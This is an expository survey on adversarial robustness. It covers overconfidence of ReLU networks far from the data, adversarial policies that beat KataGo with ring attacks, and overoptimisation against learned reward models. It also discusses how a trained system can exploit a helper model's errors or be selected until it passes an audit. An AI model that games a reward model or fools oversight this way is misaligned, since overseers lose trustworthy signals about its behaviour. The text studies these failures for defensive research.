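The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same vector v in any region, and a trained network would very rarely violate this. Suppose there are ten classes and the leading logit gains 0.1 on each of the others for every unit of α. If their constants are equal, the confidence is 23% at α = 10 and 99.96% at α = 100. If a smoothness penalty cut this slope to a tenth, the confidence would still reach 99.96%, but at α = 1,000.

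Dividing the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, fails for the same reason. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because the classifier gives high confidence to inputs away from the data.

A radial basis function network, by contrast, gives every class about the same probability far from the training data. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), one for each training example xᵢ. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal.

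The theorem needs an unbounded input space, but pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so Hein and colleagues also tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on scaled-up random noise images. The network reached 99.9% confidence at a median scaling factor α of 8.1, which puts the images well outside the valid range. When the researchers clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values, 99.9% of them still got a confidence above 95%, so the problem also occurs among valid images.

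### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods that add noise images to the training set. The first, CEDA, trains the network to give all classes equal probability on each noise image. The second, ACET, applies adversarial training to the noise images instead of photographs. It searches an l-infinity ball of radius 0.3 around each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and lowers the confidence there.

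The table gives the mean confidence in the top class for networks trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the ideal confidence for an input that belongs to none of them is 10%.

| Input | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise changed to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
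| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 images | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

CEDA lowered confidence on the noise images but not at the nearby points where confidence was highest, just as training on noisy photographs gives little protection against an attacker. ACET lowered it throughout the ball around each noise image, without reducing accuracy on the test images. ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial photographs, which it had not trained on, but the confidence score was still barely better than chance at distinguishing them from clean ones.

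Neither method helped with CIFAR-100 photographs, which look like the training data but show different objects. The protection thus depended on the kind of input used in training, and noise images are a poor substitute for unfamiliar photographs. The theorem also still applied to ACET, whose CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence at a median α of 45.3.

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture could solve the problem. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, proposed one. They add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. If G(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, the ordinary logits are linear in G(x), while the extra logit is

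w · G(x)² + b,

where the square applies to each entry and all the weights in w are positive. If an ordinary logit grows like 2t with distance t and the extra one like 0.1t², the extra class takes over at t = 20. Rashid and colleagues prove that the confidence in an ordinary class can no longer tend to 1, and that in a ReLU network the extra class wins in almost every direction.

The proof concerns the limit and does not give the distance at which the extra class dominates. At moderate distances, which include all valid images, the method relies on training the extra class on a separate set of unfamiliar images. This training is not enough without the new logit. In an illustration by Rashid and colleagues, a network trained to be unsure about outliers became less confident just outside the data but confident again farther away.

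They also note that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalisation does not bound the logits, because at test time it uses fixed averages from training. Even with bounded logits, confidence can be very high. If one class's logit is 10 higher than those of each of nine other classes, its confidence is 99.96%.

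### The set of images a network assigns to a class

Valid images include far more noise than photographs, and Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much of the space of valid images a network assigns to each class. For a class c, they consider all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 to which the network assigns class c with probability above 0.9. They call this set the perceptual manifold, but we call it the "confident set" below to avoid confusion with the data manifold.

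They sample the set as follows.

1. Draw a noise image with every value uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Move it a small step along the gradient of log p(c | x), then clip the values to the valid range.
3. Repeat until the probability of c exceeds 0.9.

With up to a million such samples per class, they estimate the dimension in two ways. The participation ratio starts from the eigenvalues λᵢ of the samples' covariance matrix, which give the variance in each principal direction:

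(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. The second estimate uses only each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and divides the larger by the smaller. In a space of dimension d, this ratio exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ, so ratios very close to 1 indicate a high dimension. The median ratio is 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500.

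For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. The nearest-neighbour estimates were about 20 for the images and at least 500 for the network, whose estimate was still growing with the number of samples. An ImageNet ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for natural images.

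Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The set of images that matched a string of random letters had as high a dimension as the set that matched "a photo of a bedroom", and the images in both looked like noise. Their threshold for a match was a similarity of 0.6, but ordinary photographs usually score only about 0.3 with a simple description, so most real photographs would fall outside these sets.

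They propose that these dimensions explain adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. In a simplified model where the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid of dimension d, the expected squared distance from a random image contains the term (3,072 − d)/6, which falls from about 510 to 2 as d rises from 10 to 3,060. A second term depends on the ellipsoid's size, so a high dimension brings the set close to the image only if the ellipsoid is also large.

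### Robust networks have smaller dimensions

If high dimension causes the vulnerability, robust networks should have confident sets of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. One was an ordinary network, and most of the others were trained with adversarial training or a variant of it, such as TRADES. Both estimates of dimension fell clearly as robust accuracy rose.

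The most robust networks still had an average participation ratio of about 250 and an average nearest-neighbour estimate of about 150, many times the values for natural images. Classes differed widely. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of the samples were recognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples looked like horses, dogs and deer, and those classes had ratios between 80 and 140. Nearly all other samples looked like noise to a person. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of natural images barely better than chance.

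Training within small balls around the training points therefore changes the classifier's behaviour far from them, although the objective doesn't require it. The change is incomplete, and training doesn't guarantee it for any particular class.

### What gradient ascent can and cannot show

Anyone can run the network on a sample and confirm that it gets more than 90% confidence. The samples do not show how common such images are, because gradient ascent finds only those it can reach from noise. A failed search is also weak evidence that no such images exist. Salvatore and colleagues could not complete the sampling for two combinations of network and class, and they left out networks with masked gradients.

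The starting point also affects the estimated dimension. A million uniform noise images would give a participation ratio of about 3,063. A tiny change to a noise image is enough to make an ordinary network confident, so the network's samples keep almost all the variation of the initial noise. The figure of 3,060 mainly shows that almost any noise image is close to one that the network classifies confidently. For the same reason, the dimension and the distance travelled from the noise are not independent measurements, although the paper treats their correlation as a second successful prediction.

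Strictly speaking, every confident set has the full 3,072 dimensions, because if the probability at an image is above 0.9, it stays above 0.9 in some small ball around that image. Robust training enlarges these balls, but they barely affect the participation ratio, which is 10.4 when the variance is 15 in each of ten directions and 0.001 in each of the others. A full-dimensional set can also have a small volume, as the cubes around the training images do.

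Using the same confidence threshold for every network complicates the comparison. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images only 60–70% confidence, while standard networks often give them 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore selects images that are unusually extreme for a robust network but ordinary for a standard one.

An earlier method gave a different trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched random flat slices of the input space for images that the network classified confidently. In three dimensions, a line usually meets a plane but misses another line. Likewise, the higher a set's dimension, the smaller the slice needed to meet it. They estimated the dimension of each class's set of confident images by taking the slice dimension at which the search reached 50% confidence and subtracting it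 from 3,072, the dimension of the input space. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was above 3,000 for every class, which agrees with the later result.

But Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional sets were more robust to Gaussian noise and common image corruptions, whereas in the 2026 comparison the networks with lower-dimensional sets were more robust to attacks. Both results can be true, since the studies used different thresholds and estimates and measured different kinds of robustness. Together, though, they make it harder to treat dimension as the single cause of fragility. A direct test would be to train a network to have lower-dimensional sets and then attack it, but none of the 18 networks was trained this way.

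## Go programs, learned rewards and the argument about safety

Smoothness training leaves a classifier's behaviour far from the data mostly undetermined. Whether this matters for safety depends on who or what chooses the inputs. Specially trained opponents have beaten superhuman Go programs by steering games into unusual positions, and AI systems trained to maximise the score from a learned reward model find answers that the model scores too highly. Neither case involves a small perturbation of a natural input.

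### How weak players beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search looks ahead. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches.

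Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers specifically to beat KataGo. Each attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

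The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games that followed.

Training a new opponent against the patched program produced a different attack. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

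| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the patched program and the others are for the original. With 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than any human, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The attacker trained with about 14% of KataGo's training compute and loses to amateurs, so it does not beat KataGo by playing better Go.

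A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records. The expert then played a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help, winning more than 90% of games, and won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Winning by ordinary good play is much harder. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour.

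### Why a perturbation ball does not fit Go

The positions in the ring attack are legal, and human players can evaluate them correctly, but they rarely appeared in training. Local smoothness would be the wrong goal here, because a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a position containing a ring and a position that differed by one stone and had no ring. Penalising changes in prediction between neighbouring positions would discourage the network from distinguishing such pairs.

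Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, define robustness by three criteria, none of which uses a distance between inputs. A robust program should not make losing mistakes that a human would avoid, training an opponent to beat it should take a lot of compute, and the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

An unfamiliar position may be harmless. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes several attacks on models that generate sequences of moves. One attacker picks the legal move after which the model is most likely to reply with an illegal move. Another picks the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so it reaches unfamiliar positions without aiming at errors. KataGo's opponents were trained to win, so they aimed at errors and reached unfamiliar positions as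 a by-product.

### Defences for Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old attacker then won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, adding about 50% to its training compute. It then used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

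Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of this defence and tried two others. One was iterated adversarial training, in which they alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds, and the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network determines whether a group is alive by a local rule that fails for large groups.

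| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by an outside attacker | 512 | 81% |
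| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by an outside attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work by FAR.AI, the non-profit research institute that carried it out. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. This line of play depends on taking one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule prohibits.

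The nine-round program beat all the earlier attackers it had trained against, but not new ones. The training still gave some protection, since the outside attacker, which had no access to the intermediate versions, stopped improving at a 4% win rate against the program at 4,096 visits. The ninth attacker had trained through every round, an advantage few real attackers would have.

The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits even to the original attacker, which had never played against it, so convolution is not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to judge rings correctly. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the attacks on the nine-round program and the transformer were still ring attacks. The defenders had seen many examples of one kind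 of mistake without learning the general rule, which amateurs pick up easily.

Training against a fixed attack took little compute, but in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, so that a defender can train against many more of them. They also suggest using training methods that maintain a varied population of opponents.

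### Optimising against a learned reward

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is trained to get high scores from it. At best, the reward model is reliable only on answers like the ones people compared, but training pushes the chatbot towards whatever answers score highest, even if they are unlike those.

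Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. Collecting fresh human judgements throughout would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised a language model against these smaller models. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

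They measured how far the optimised language model π had moved from the original π₀ by d = √KL(π ‖ π₀). The large model's score, relative to its starting value, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model likes best. For reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Under best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. More training data and larger reward models improved the true score.

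A simple example explains part of this. Suppose one answer in a million is gibberish that the reward model gives its top score, and the model scores every other answer correctly. Testing 10,000 random answers would probably miss the fault. Best-of-100 sampling returns gibberish about once in 10,000 attempts, but best-of-a-million returns it 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can find the gibberish with fewer samples, because it reinforces whatever features raise the score.

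FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that reward models for text overrate gibberish even when developers repeatedly update them during training. Human judges can also overrate bad results. The essay mentions a system that learned to look as if it had grasped an object.

### Rare inputs and chosen inputs

One could reply that regions far from the data matter little because natural inputs almost never fall there. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) use this argument in a proof in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*. They study datasets in which some classes have far fewer examples than others, and want adversarial training to concentrate on perturbed images whose internal features still resemble those of the correct class.

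Their method minimises the average over the training data of

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [L(x + δ, y) − λ · d(x + δ)],

plus a separate term that spreads the classes evenly. Here d is the squared distance between the image's features and an estimated manifold for its class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The proof concerns the ordinary robust risk, which is the average of the largest loss in each ball. It splits this risk into a part from worst-case points near the manifold and a part, R_off, from those far away. Since data far from the manifold have a negligible probability ρ, the proof concludes that

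R_off ≤ ρ · L_max,

where L_max is the largest possible loss.

This step fails because the attacker chooses the worst-case point. The correct factor is the share of natural inputs whose worst nearby point lies off the manifold, and this share can be 100% even if no natural input lies off the manifold. In the two-dimensional example with a = 10, suppose the data are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with probability 1/2. Points off the line x₂ = 0 have probability zero, so the bound gives R_off = 0. But an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 can change the score by 0.1 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.1, enough to flip both answers.

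The proof also adds the distance term where the training objective subtracts it. With a plus sign, the objective trivially bounds the robust risk, because adding a positive term cannot lower the maximum. With the minus sign used in training, the loss at the worst point can exceed the bracketed maximum by as much as the value of λd there, so this bound gets looser as λ grows. The penalty does guarantee that the training attack stays near the manifold, because d at the point it selects can exceed d at the clean image by at most L_max/λ. However, it does not restrict later attacks on the trained model.

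The experiments are more favourable than the theory. They use AutoAttack, which does not take the manifold into account. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, adding only the manifold term raised robust accuracy from 25.9% to 27.6% overall and from 12.1% to 15.8% on the rare classes. The full method reached 34.6% in the main results, although another table gives 31.5% for what appears to be the same setting. It is unclear how much the manifold contributed. As written, the loss for the model of each class's features is lowest when that model always returns the class average. In that case, d is only the distance from an average.

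The probability argument holds for inputs that nobody selects. If a fruit-sorting machine misjudges one apple in a million and the apples keep arriving from the same orchards, it will make about 1,000 mistakes in a billion apples. The same error rate gives no protection if a supplier can search for misjudged apples and send only those. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with concentric spheres, attackers found errors even though none had appeared in 20 million random tests.

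### Vulnerable helpers

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that robustness to adversarial inputs is central to safety. Many plans for safe AI use a helper system, such as a reward model, to train or check a more powerful main system. Training that rewards the main system for a high score from the helper also rewards it for exploiting the helper's mistakes. This can happen without an outside attacker and without the main system intending to deceive.

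FAR.AI rated several plans by how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how strong its incentive would be.

| Plan | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted human oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitating a model that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
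| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective, as FAR.AI acknowledges, and so are its estimates of when researchers will solve adversarial robustness. It gives a 20% chance that they solve it before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never do. It counts the problem as solved if nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if some smaller losses still occur.

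The Go results support the claim that a system can be very skilled on average and still make exploitable errors. They are less direct evidence about helpers, because the Go attackers were trained solely to beat one frozen opponent. The reward-model experiments are closer to the situation that worries FAR.AI, since ordinary training was enough to expose the errors. But those experiments show a loss of quality, and concluding that overrated answers could lead to a catastrophe requires further assumptions about what the main system can do and what the helper fails to notice.

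### Whether small perturbations are the right target

Research on small perturbations may address the wrong problem, even if inputs chosen by an attacker matter. Real attackers don't have to stay within 8/255 of an original image. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues described many other options, such as rotating an image, adding a conspicuous patch or picking an unmodified photograph that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can also cover the sign.

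Training a model to resist small perturbations may make it less accurate on images changed in other ways. Dong Yin and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Fog changes an image gradually over large areas, while the small perturbations used in training mostly add fine detail. On this view, adversarial examples are the worst case of a general failure to cope with changes in the data, and researchers should test many kinds of change.

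This is a good reason not to treat robust accuracy at 8/255 as a measure of safety. But broader tests of ordinary changes would not be enough either. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring weakness before their attack, which found it by searching for errors. Small-perturbation tests also search for errors, and a vision system that fails them has an exploitable fault, even if passing them is little evidence of robustness to rotations or fog.

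### Whether safety needs worst-case robustness

A more radical objection is that a safe system may not need to withstand every possible input. For some judgements, that may be impossible. A tiny change to a business plan can decide whether the business succeeds, so even a perfect rule for identifying profitable plans would have a very irregular boundary between profitable and unprofitable ones. Adversarial training also requires a list of permitted attacks and the correct answer for each input. If the attacker is a powerful AI system that can propose anything, the list has no clear limits, and people may misjudge the strangest proposals.

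An alternative is to build systems in which nothing searches for the judge's errors. FAR.AI gives imitation learning as an example, because matching human demonstrations creates little incentive to find strange inputs. It also grants that a well-intentioned main system is not necessarily dangerous just because someone could exploit it, especially if it can repair its own faults. FAR.AI prefers research on "fault-tolerant" methods to further work on robustness itself. These methods would keep the main system safe even if its helpers had exploitable errors.

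The search is hard to avoid, even with an auditing tool that takes no part in training. A company that has spent heavily on a model will probably adjust and retrain it after a failed audit. Suppose that every version is unsafe and has an independent 5% chance of passing. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one version has passed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. By retrying until a version passes, the company unintentionally selects for a model that fools the audit. Imitation reaches roughly human performance at best. Outsiders can also trick a system into harmful acts even if its intentions are good.

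How much robustness a system needs therefore depends on how much selection it will face and how much harm a single error can cause. Software that sorts a photo album needs little robustness. A reward model must be reliable on every answer training can reach, and a system that controls something dangerous in public must withstand people who look for its mistakes.

### Abstaining, detecting unfamiliar inputs and limiting optimisation

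Another possible defence besides smoothness is for a system to decline to answer when it is unsure, but this would not have helped KataGo, which was over 99% confident in positions where it was about to lose. A reliable measure of uncertainty would have to come from something other than the estimate that the attacker had already exploited.

A separate detector could flag unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a human, but it would have to distinguish harmful novelty from harmless novelty, since nearly every long Go game reaches positions that nobody has seen before. Attackers can also target a learned detector. Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet's detectors by adding one term per detector to their attack objective. For learned rewards, a cautious version of this idea gives low scores to unfamiliar answers or to answers on which several reward models disagree. This removes the incentive for the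 model being trained to seek out such answers, provided the reward models do not share the same error.

Developers can also limit how hard they optimise. If bad answers have probability μ under the original language model, best-of-n sampling returns one with probability at most nμ. With μ at one in a billion and n = 20, this bound is two in 100 million. The probability argument that failed against an attacker holds here because the system chooses among only a few samples from the original model.

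Reinforcement learning usually limits the divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) instead, through a penalty. If the divergence is at most K, the probability q of a bad answer after training must satisfy

q log(q/μ) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − μ)) ≤ K.

For K = 2 and the same μ, this allows q to reach about 11%. Best-of-20 sampling also has a divergence of about 2, but it is millions of times safer by this measure because it cannot concentrate the whole change on one rare kind of answer. A small divergence therefore does not guarantee that training has avoided the reward model's errors. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, penalising the divergence worked much like stopping training early, and did not improve the true score reachable at a given distance from the original model.

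Such limits work only on optimisation that the developer controls. Against outside attackers, Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that change during an attack, because all their attackers trained against a fixed opponent. A program that learned from its losses could stop an exploit after a few games. FAR.AI also finds this promising, but warns that a system that learns from its opponents lets them influence its training data.
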